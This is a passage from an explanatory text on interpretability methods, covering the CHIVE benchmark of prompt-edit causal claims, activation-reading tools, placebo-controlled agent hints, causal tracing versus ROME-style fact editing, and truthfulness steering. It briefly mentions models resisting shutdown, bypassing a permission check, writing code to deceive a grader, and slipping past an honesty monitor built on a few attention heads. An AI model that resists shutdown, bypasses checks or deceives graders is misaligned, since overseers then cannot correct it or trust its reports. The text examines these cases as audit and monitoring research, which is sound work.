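Replacing either of the original names, as in "a and min" and "max and offset", removed most of the errors, which suggests that the two names mislead Gemma mostly in combination. The name "offset" may also help because it describes what the second parameter does, but "a" and "b" worked even better without describing anything. The rest of the script seems to make little difference, because Gemma made the mistake just as often without it.

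The agent's report is less convincing about two ideas it rejects. It says the explanatory comment barely helped, but the drop in the error rate from 87% to 73% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the comment may have had no effect or may have prevented errors in as many as a third of the answers.

The agent also considered whether Gemma avoided mentioning bugs in order to be helpful. It asked Gemma to look for bugs and rejected this explanation because 43% of the answers were still wrong, but the request had halved the error rate. Gemma may sometimes avoid criticising code, or the request may make it check its work more carefully. As with shutdown, the fact that an instruction reduces a failure doesn't show that the failure happened because the instruction was missing.

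In an example from *Sample binary causal claims*, a page of CHIVE's results, a user had written a database field called relatedReviews in Django, a Python framework for building websites. In 22 of 30 answers, the model called it related_reviews, which follows the usual Python style but would make the code fail. Asking the model to use the exact names reduced this error from about 73% to 13%. Few people would conclude from this that the model changed the name because it lacked that instruction.

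The agent learned more about the cause by renaming the field xyzFooBar. The wrong name, related_reviews, then appeared in none of 30 answers. This count is weak evidence by itself, because the model had no reason to write related_reviews once the field had another name. But the model also copied xyzFooBar exactly instead of converting it to the usual style, and it kept the original spelling of relatedReviews when that was a different type of field. These results suggest that the model applies the usual style to a particular kind of field when the name converts naturally.

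CHIVE can also test the reasons a model gives for its choices. Before choosing two programmes from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was picking *Phineas and Ferb* because it was a big hit. The model picked this programme in all 30 answers when it was first in the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. Reasoning like Gemini's in the shutdown experiments can therefore suggest an explanation, but investigators still need to test it.

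### Deciding which claims are true

CHIVE uses its experiments to create a test for other methods of explaining models. Each question in the test is a claim that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The test leaves out changes in between, including the 43-point reduction in Gemma's errors from the request to find bugs.

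The gap between the thresholds reduces mistakes due to chance. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the measured rates will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time. They will differ by 50 points or more slightly more than once in 10,000 experiments. The researchers will therefore discard many edits that have no effect, but they will almost never label one as having a large effect.

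This precaution also limits which behaviours the test can include. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of answers, an edit that eliminates it reduces the rate by only 40 points and does not qualify as true. The test therefore favours frequent behaviours whose causes a single edit can remove.

The researchers also filter the claims in three ways. A language model rates how concrete the proposed cause is, and they keep only claims that score at least 3 out of 4. This removes cases such as a story whose main character changes name after almost any change to the prompt. Another agent then repeats each experiment from a description of the edit to check that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording. Finally, a model that hasn't seen the results compares the old and new prompts and flags edits that changed more than one thing. This filter should remove edits like DeepMind's shutdown prompt, which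 made two changes.

For Gemma, the researchers began with 4,433 claims. Rating them for concreteness and balancing the numbers of true and false claims left 1,637, and the other two checks cut this to 1,294. Claims that pass may still have confounders, since language models made many of the decisions. But each label comes from measured answers, so an incorrect explanation from the agent does not make the label incorrect.

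### Whether reading activations helps predict the effect of an edit

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read activations: a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic had used the first two kinds of tool to investigate Opus 4.6.

Each AI agent received a conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times. None could change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The table shows each agent's AUC, a measure of how well it ranked true claims above false ones, on the 1,294 claims about Gemma.

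| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of words the agent could examine in each call. With Opus 4.8, the resulting changes in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools also didn't help predict the behavior of a second model, Qwen3-8B. Three of the four researchers had helped develop the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

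The agents did take the tools' output into account. With the autoencoder's descriptions, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One mistake shows how an accurate description can mislead. A user asked Gemma about the goals that people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the agent thought Gemma had chosen a celebrity. It lowered its estimate, from 0.56 to 0.32, of the probability that changing the default would matter, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

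The descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For each of 479 true claims, the researchers used a language model to search the descriptions for an explicit causal statement, and found one for only 3 claims. When they included descriptions at every word of the conversation, not just those the agent selected, they found one for 1.2% of the claims.

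Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed connection for 47% of true claims and 30% of false claims. Adding these clues to the predictions made from the conversation alone increased the AUC by 0.001. The agents could probably have inferred most of this information from the conversation.

The researchers also questioned how much the autoencoder had contributed to Anthropic's investigation of Opus 4.6. They described Opus 4.6's behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the causes Anthropic had found, and asked each for five possible explanations. They did this ten times with each model. For the switch to Russian, Opus 4.1 included faulty training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. For the misreported tool result, both models included Anthropic's explanation in their first three guesses every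 time.

The people who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, so they may have given clues without meaning to. Also, when a correct guess appears among several incorrect ones, an investigator still doesn't know which to pursue. Still, the result weakens the argument that Anthropic needed to read activations to think of these causes.

### Why the tools might still help in an audit

A summary published with *Would this change your answer?* gives several reasons why the result may not apply to safety audits. Auditors use these tools mainly when they can't check the cause by changing the prompt. For example, they may want to know whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. CHIVE, however, contains only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain.

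Most of CHIVE's behaviours are also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to deceive a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly, which would give the tools more to detect. Auditors can focus on cases where a tool gives a surprising result, while CHIVE includes many ordinary cases.

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where investigators look for a behaviour that others have deliberately trained into a model. There, the tools often reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, so an investigator must work out which of many visible features matters.

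Audits also often concern what a model believed, and evidence about a belief may be useful even if it doesn't predict the effect of any edit. But the researchers point out that claims about a model's beliefs often imply claims about what caused its behavior. An auditor might report that a model bypassed a permission check because it thought the bypass was legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, and reading its activations doesn't establish that.

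These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools identify causes in audits. The researchers say causal claims based on such tools should be treated as only suggestive until the tools do better on tests like this one. They recommend confirming the claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also suggest that auditors separate what a tool revealed from what someone could have learned by reading the conversation.

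### Comparing a useful hint with a placebo

Adding a message to a prompt can change a model's behaviour even if the message contains nothing useful. It makes the prompt longer, interrupts the task and may lead the model to reconsider its plan. Medical researchers use placebos to address a similar problem. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to investigate why AI agents failed at simulated computer security tasks.

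In one task, the agent had to find a particular value on a small network, complete a series of steps and then use the value again. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failed runs it never found the value, so forgetting the value could explain at most one failure.

After reading the records of the failed runs, the researchers suspected that Gemini was misidentifying the type of service it was dealing with. It kept trying to log in to one service instead of looking for information on the web services. To test this, they wrote a hint that identified the type of each service without saying where the value was, and a placebo with the same number of lines and bytes but no useful information.

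The main experiment used 92 new versions of the task. Gemini attempted each version three times, once with the hint, once with the placebo and once with no extra message. Both messages arrived after the second completed command. The researchers set the messages, the order of the runs and the main measure of success in advance.

Technical faults left 87 complete pairs of runs with the hint and the placebo. Gemini found the value in 83 of the runs with the hint (95.4%) and 57 of those with the placebo (65.5%). The outcome differed in 32 pairs, with the hint doing better in 29 and the placebo in 3. If the content of the message made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either message. The probability of a split at least this uneven would then be

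2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960)/2³² ≈ 0.0000026

where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 32 pairs could favour the placebo. The conclusion was the same whether the researchers counted the five placebo runs lost to faults as successes or as failures.

The placebo did not help. In the 85 versions with valid runs for both conditions, Gemini found the value 65% of the time with the placebo and 73% with no message. The improvement with the hint therefore came from its content, which supports the explanation that Gemini had confused the services. The result does not show that this confusion caused every failure, since Gemini often found the value without the hint.

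A shutdown experiment could use the same design. One group of runs would receive a sentence saying that shutdown takes priority, and another would receive a sentence of equal length about something irrelevant, such as how to format the answers. Any difference between the groups would come from the content of the shutdown sentence, but that sentence could still work by overriding a motive rather than by clearing up confusion.

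Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same messages and versions of the task. This time the hint made the model less likely to find the value. It found the value in 72 of 91 runs with the hint, compared with 90 of 91 with the placebo. When the newer model did find the value, it completed the task only 36% of the time, compared with 98% for the older model. Most of its failures therefore came after it had found the value, and the researchers did not determine what caused them.

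## Editing a stored fact: does it work best where the fact was located?

Rewriting a prompt can show which words lead to an error, but not which part of the model produces it. If a model states a wrong or outdated fact, a developer might hope to find where the model stores that fact and correct it there without changing anything else. In 2022, researchers published one method for locating a stored fact and another for editing it. They took the success of their edits as confirmation that they had found the right location. A year later, another group tested whether edits work better at the location the 2022 method identifies, and found almost no connection.

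### Tracing a fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed both methods in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the Space Needle is the subject and Seattle is the object. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

Their method for finding facts, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three kinds of run:

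1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its activations at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about which building the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there. They repeat this for each token and layer.

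Two differences summarise the results:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of the right answer in each run. The figures in this example are invented.

| Invented data | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted run | 0.05 | |
| Layer 15 restored at "Needle" | 0.50 | 0.45 |
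| Layer 15 restored at "in" | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The total effect is 0.75. Restoring the activation at "Needle" recovers 0.45 of that, or 60%, so this activation carries much of the information the answer depends on. Restoring the one at "in" recovers less than 3%.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

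In a further test, the researchers restored an activation while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect. Holding the attention outputs instead did not cause this loss. Information restored in early layers therefore seems to need the middle-layer MLPs to reach the answer.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts. In their account, these MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject at the last token of its name and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the sentence. The researchers also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

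The tracing does not fully support the proposal. Restoring an activation shows that information about Seattle is present at that point in the run, but the information could have come from the weights of that layer or any earlier one.

### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

Meng and colleagues tested the proposal by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters a single matrix W in one MLP. This matrix multiplies the activations of the MLP's neurons, k, to produce the MLP's output, v = Wk. They treat W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that contains facts about it.

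ROME first computes the key, k\*. It runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the neurons' activations at the last token of the name.

Next, ROME uses gradients to search for a new value vector, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer when v\* replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its location to Paris.

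Finally, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix that summarises the keys found in a sample of Wikipedia text, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = r(v\* − Wk\*), where r = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

r measures how much k overlaps with the edited key, k\*. It is 1 for k\* itself and 0 for a key with no overlap. If another tower's key has r = 0.2, its output shifts a fifth as much as the Space Needle's. Of all the matrices that map k\* to v\*, the edited one fits the existing key-value pairs with the least squared error.

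Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the model preferred the right answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the false facts, but it reduced this figure to 40.4%.

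The edited model sometimes went beyond repeating the new fact and wrote other things consistent with it. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to rephrased prompts best at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region, so the researchers concluded that the MLPs there store the facts.

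### Comparing the trace and the edit fact by fact

Even if the middle layers are, on average, both where facts are located and where editing works best, a particular fact's location may not predict where to edit it. Middle layers might be the easiest place to edit any fact, wherever the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared location and editing success for each fact separately.

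The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 by default, and a successor called MEMIT spreads the change over several nearby layers. But for many facts, the strongest causal tracing effect was well outside this range, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, editing layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

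Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was some knowledge to locate. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success mainly by the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

For example, if an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 0.02 to 0.99, it has gained 0.97 out of a possible 0.98, so the score is 99%. A paraphrase score applies the same formula to rephrased prompts. A neighbourhood score starts at 1 and falls as the edit changes the answers for similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris.

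They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered, which was 60% at "Needle" in the invented example. They restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

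The researchers then used regression to calculate how much of the variation in the rewrite score they could predict from the layer, the tracing effect or both.

| Information used for prediction | Share of variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

Beyond what the layer explained, the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variation. This is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because edits succeeded almost everywhere. Much of what the layer explained probably came from the poor results at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The layer explained less of the variation in paraphrase scores, at 27.9%, but adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

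Hase and colleagues also got similar results with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with ablation in place of restoration. One possible explanation is that GPT-J spreads most facts over so many layers that every edit reaches part of the fact. To test this, they looked at 74 facts for which only a few layers had strong tracing effects. For these facts, tracing explained just 0.2% more of the variation.

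### Looking for an edit that matches the trace

Causal tracing restores a true answer after researchers obscure the subject, whereas ROME inserts a false answer while the subject is clear. This difference might hide a real connection between where a fact is located and where editing works best, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task. In their example, the model must say where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

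They repeated each task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, one limited to a single layer and one to five layers. The last column shows how much tracing added to the share of variation explained by the layer, for the editing method where it added the most.

| Editing task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Clear | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
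| Tracing reversal | Clear | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more probable | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Clear | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Clear | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Obscured by noise | Make "Spain" more probable | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing is the editing task most similar to causal tracing, and it showed the closest match between tracing results and editing success. It has the same aim as fact amplification and differs only in the noise that obscures the subject, so the noise probably accounts for the stronger connection. But nobody needs to edit a model to answer questions about obscured subjects. Even in this task, editing an early or middle layer for every fact worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer.

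The result for fact erasure matters more in practice. Tracing gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, although a developer who wants to delete private information might expect knowing its location to help.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing reveal different things. Tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the model's answer. A successful edit in one place therefore doesn't show that the model originally got the fact from there.

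An edit could plausibly work in a layer that didn't store the fact, because the residual stream is a running sum and a large enough addition in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. ROME's search for v\* finds an MLP output that makes the new answer the most likely one despite what the other layers add. The update replaces only what that MLP contributed for the subject, and the calculation doesn't require the MLP to have held the old fact.

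The 2022 account arguably predicted some of this. If any middle MLP can hold any fact, edits should succeed in many middle layers. However, ROME also scored above 96% at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are not middle layers. And the more layers an edit can succeed in, the less its success in one of them shows about where the original fact was stored.

The two groups also disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues relied on a finding that researchers can reorder a transformer's layers with little effect, while Hase and colleagues say that arbitrary swaps greatly damage performance. If layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, it is harder to explain why an edit works at almost any layer.

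Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They tested fact by fact whether tracing results predict editing success across layers, but note that researchers have not yet done this for tokens. They also studied only short English statements in two fairly small models, so results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or other ways of locating it.

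### Locating a fact in order to remove it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found such a result by changing both how they located facts and how they measured success. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and found that edits guided by it were often no better than updating the entire model. They argue that methods that measure only effects on the output tend to find the components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing those components can leave the fact available by another route.

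They looked instead for the layers that add the fact to the residual stream. Their main dataset linked each of 1,567 athletes to one of three sports. They trained probes to read the correct sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, changing the sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing, and also in randomly chosen ones.

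On multiple-choice questions, a format the researchers had not used for editing, edits to the layers chosen with probes produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits elsewhere.

The researchers also tried to undo the edits by retraining each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then testing it on the other half. Models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% for models edited in the layers chosen with probes.

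Finally, the researchers applied probes to the edited models. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Their accuracy was much lower after edits to the chosen layers. This is the weakest of the three results because the researchers had used probes to choose those layers, so editing them was likely to disrupt what a probe can read. The multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem.

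Guo and colleagues therefore show that localisation can help with editing, but their results do not contradict Hase and colleagues' finding. ROME's rewrite score measures only whether the model gives a new answer to a particular prompt, and an edit in almost any layer can achieve that. Removing the old answer in every format is harder, and success at this did depend on where the edit was made. But the retraining result comes from a single task. On CounterFact, retraining recovered nothing regardless of where the researchers had made the edit, so it could not distinguish between the methods.

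### Implications that do not follow

Editing a fact in a model does not always change what follows from that fact, though it should if editing worked the way a person learns. Meng and colleagues noted that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both requires two edits.

RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and others published in 2024, tests such implications systematically. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The model should give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the model's answer about the sibling of that company's founder should also change. Its answer about the name of Prince's mother should stay the same.

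*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. It compares MEMIT with AlphaEdit and SUIT, two newer methods designed to limit an edit's effect on other knowledge.

| Type of question | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, with another name for the subject | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Facts that follow logically from the edited one | 21% | 26% | 19% |
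| Facts about the new object, such as the new sibling's profession | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Questions that identify the subject indirectly, such as by the company he founded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | 60% | 50% | 22% |

Models edited with AlphaEdit or SUIT always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the subject, but they got at most about a quarter of the logical consequences right. *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes these consequences as the hardest part of the benchmark. Models edited with MEMIT failed most questions that just used another name, so many of those edits may not have worked at all in this test. The identical zeros for indirect questions might reflect a problem with the questions as well as the edits.

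RippleEdits scores can also be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) warns that a model can answer some of the questions by copying from the edited fact. For example, one question asks for the sibling of Paisley Park's founder, and the correct answer is the name that the edit inserted. A model that repeated this name whenever a question mentioned siblings would be right without working out who the founder was.

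*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures both missing and unwanted changes after an edit. Averaged over several common editing methods, about 62.5% of the facts that should have changed as a consequence of the edit did so. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, the models answered about 64.7% correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it.

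Some models struggle to combine two facts even when they can recall each one, so a missing implication isn't always caused by the edit. Before attributing the failure to the edit, researchers need to check that the unedited model could answer the same kind of question about the original fact, such as naming the profession of Prince's real sibling.

### Damage to the rest of the model

An edit can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured this using perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse. Single ROME edits raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in extreme cases to more than a million. ROME had much less effect on two newer models, raising perplexity from 9.46 to 9.59 in LLaMA-3.2 and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5. MEMIT barely changed the perplexity of GPT-2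 XL, even with 1,000 edits at once.

The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a series of ROME edits can make a model collapse. A corrected version, r-ROME, prevents the collapse, but performance on other tasks still declines slowly as edits accumulate.

Some of the errors come from how later layers respond to an edit. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) links wrong answers about unrelated facts to attention heads that give too much weight to the edited subject. If the prompt mentions that subject and then asks about something else, the inserted fact can affect the answer.

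### Bringing the original answer back

Holmov and colleagues suspected that this excessive attention is how edits work. On their account, editing the fact that Marie Curie discovered radium adds such a strong signal for the new answer, "krypton", that later attention layers mostly pass on that signal. The information about radium would stay in the model without reaching the output.

They tested this by looking for weights that every edit depends on. They trained a single mask, a pattern of zeros and ones that removes some of the weights in an edited matrix, on 3,000 ROME edits, then applied it to 1,700 new ones. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the matrix's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of the new edits, compared with 0.2% without the mask. Across ROME and MEMIT in three models, the mask's success rate on new edits ranged from 68% to 82%.

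A mask trained on other facts contains no information about Marie Curie, so if the edit had erased the model's only record of radium, removing a few more weights could not have restored the answer. The result is strong evidence that most of these edits left the information somewhere in the model.

The evidence about attention is less conclusive. Holmov and colleagues calculated how much each layer added to the score of each answer, and found that the mask removed the unusually large contributions from attention. This calculation is a form of attribution and does not show what changing the attention alone would do. When they kept the mask in place while making new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still worked without the masked weights, although the researchers call those weights necessary for editing.

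Adding a prefix to the prompt can often restore the answer a model gave before an edit, without further changes to its weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on another 1,000. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the model's original top prediction for 80% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary text tokens did so for 49%.

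In ROME's formula, an edit has its full effect only when the current key matches the edited one, which could explain how this works. MEMIT uses the same kind of keys, and Baser and colleagues found that the prefix changed them enough to shrink MEMIT's additions by 64% to 87%. But the additions shrank by similar amounts for facts that the prefix failed to restore, so a weaker edit alone doesn't explain the recovery.

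The prefix also helped unedited models, raising their average accuracy on factual questions from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. Some of the recovery may therefore come from a general improvement in answering such questions. Baser and colleagues note that recovering the original answer does not prove that the original record is intact.

These results make it hard to argue that a successful ROME or MEMIT edit has changed the stored fact itself. If an edit replaced the only record of a fact, it should work best where that record was stored, the model's other answers should follow the new fact, and a general-purpose mask or prefix should not bring the old one back. However, a model might keep several records of the same fact, such as one for each direction of the sentence about the Space Needle. An edit could then replace one record and leave the others, with much the same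 results as an edit that only overrode the original answer.

Researchers could use invented facts to test more cleanly whether any of the original information survives an edit. They could teach one copy of a model that a fictional scientist was born in Oslo and leave a second copy untaught. They would then edit both copies to answer "Lima" and give both the same prefix, trained on other facts. If only the first copy answered "Oslo", the information must have survived the edit, because the edit and prefix would be identical in both.

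## Making a model truthful by editing randomly chosen attention heads

ROME and MEMIT change particular facts. Researchers have also tried to change general tendencies, such as how often a model repeats popular misconceptions. Both kinds of edit raise the question of whether the edited part is the one the model normally uses. Editing a few attention heads can make a model more truthful, but the model may not normally use those heads to tell truth from falsehood.

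### Choosing heads with probes

The best-known method is from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They ran LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, on each question followed by one of its answers, and saved the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

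Li and colleagues selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. For each one, they subtracted its average output on false answers from its average output on true answers, which gave a direction θ, scaled to length 1. While the model writes an answer, they replace the head's output x at every token with

x + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength. This is a form of steering.

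The score was the share of answers that were truthful multiplied by the share that were informative, so a model could not do well by always replying "I have no comment". The intervention raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Two controls suggested that the choice of directions and heads mattered. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions and 42.3% with the chosen directions at the chosen heads. Steering all the heads gave only 35.4%. Li and colleagues said they made no claims about how the intervention works inside the model, but they concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play "an outsized role" in processing truthfulness.

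The original experiment did not compare the chosen heads with random ones. Wang and Veitch (2025) added this control in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, when they repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B with 16 heads. They drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, calculated steering vectors for them in the same way and tried a range of strengths. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The exact p-value deserves some caution, because ranking one chosen set against 16 random ones can't give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06. A figure this small must depend on further measurements or on assumptions about how the scores vary.

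Still, this looks like good evidence of localisation, and Transluce used the same kind of control for the Bible-verse neurons. But the random heads were in different places from the chosen ones and also received worse steering vectors. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and the difference between its average outputs for the two will be mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore asked how well the random heads would do with the best possible edit.

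### Training the best edit at a given place

To look for the best edit, Wang and Veitch needed a measure of success that a computer could optimise. They paired true and false answers to the same question and used IPO, an objective from research on training models to match preferences. For a question x with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, let

m = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

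where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives an answer and π is the probability after the edit. The quantity m is positive if the edit has made the true answer more likely relative to the false one. Training minimises the sum, over all the pairs, of

(m − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets how large a change the researchers want. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, which means multiplying the odds of the true answer against the false one by e, or about 2.7. With τ = 0.1, the smallest value they used, the target is 5 and the odds should rise about 148-fold. Because the objective also penalises overshooting, training doesn't keep pushing the two answers apart indefinitely.

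They also needed to confine the edit to particular heads. In each layer, the model multiplies the output of head h by that head's own matrix, W_h, and adds the result to the residual stream. The edit adds one more term:

edited stream = original stream + (a · o) × Σ W_h b_h

The vector o lists the outputs from all the heads in the layer, and a is a list of trained numbers of the same length. Their dot product, a · o, is a single number that sets the strength of the edit at each token. The vector b_h is the direction added at head h. It is zero for heads that were not chosen, so the edit enters the stream only through the chosen heads. Like ROME, this is a rank-one change to a weight matrix, but training adjusts it to produce truthful answers in general instead of one new fact.

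Applying such edits to all the heads made the model's answers almost perfectly truthful and informative, far more so than the original steering method did. Editing only the 16 chosen heads worked about as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits for the same random sets of heads that had performed poorly before, and these edits often worked just as well.

Editing 16 heads could give the training too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also picked 24 heads at random and trained an edit for each one alone. Five of these edits worked as well as editing all the heads. None of those five heads had an accurate probe, so accurate probes weren't needed to find a place that works. If the 24 heads are typical, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be enough on their own, with a 95% interval of roughly 95 to 415. The other 19 edits did less well, so location does affect how easily an edit can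 control truthfulness.

If editing certain heads makes a model truthful, people can therefore infer that those heads can control how truthful its answers are, but not that the model handles truthfulness there, since many other heads can control it too. This matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a model's honesty by watching 16 heads. Wang and Veitch point out that such monitoring would require the heads to be necessary for the behaviour, because otherwise a change elsewhere could make the model untruthful without affecting them.

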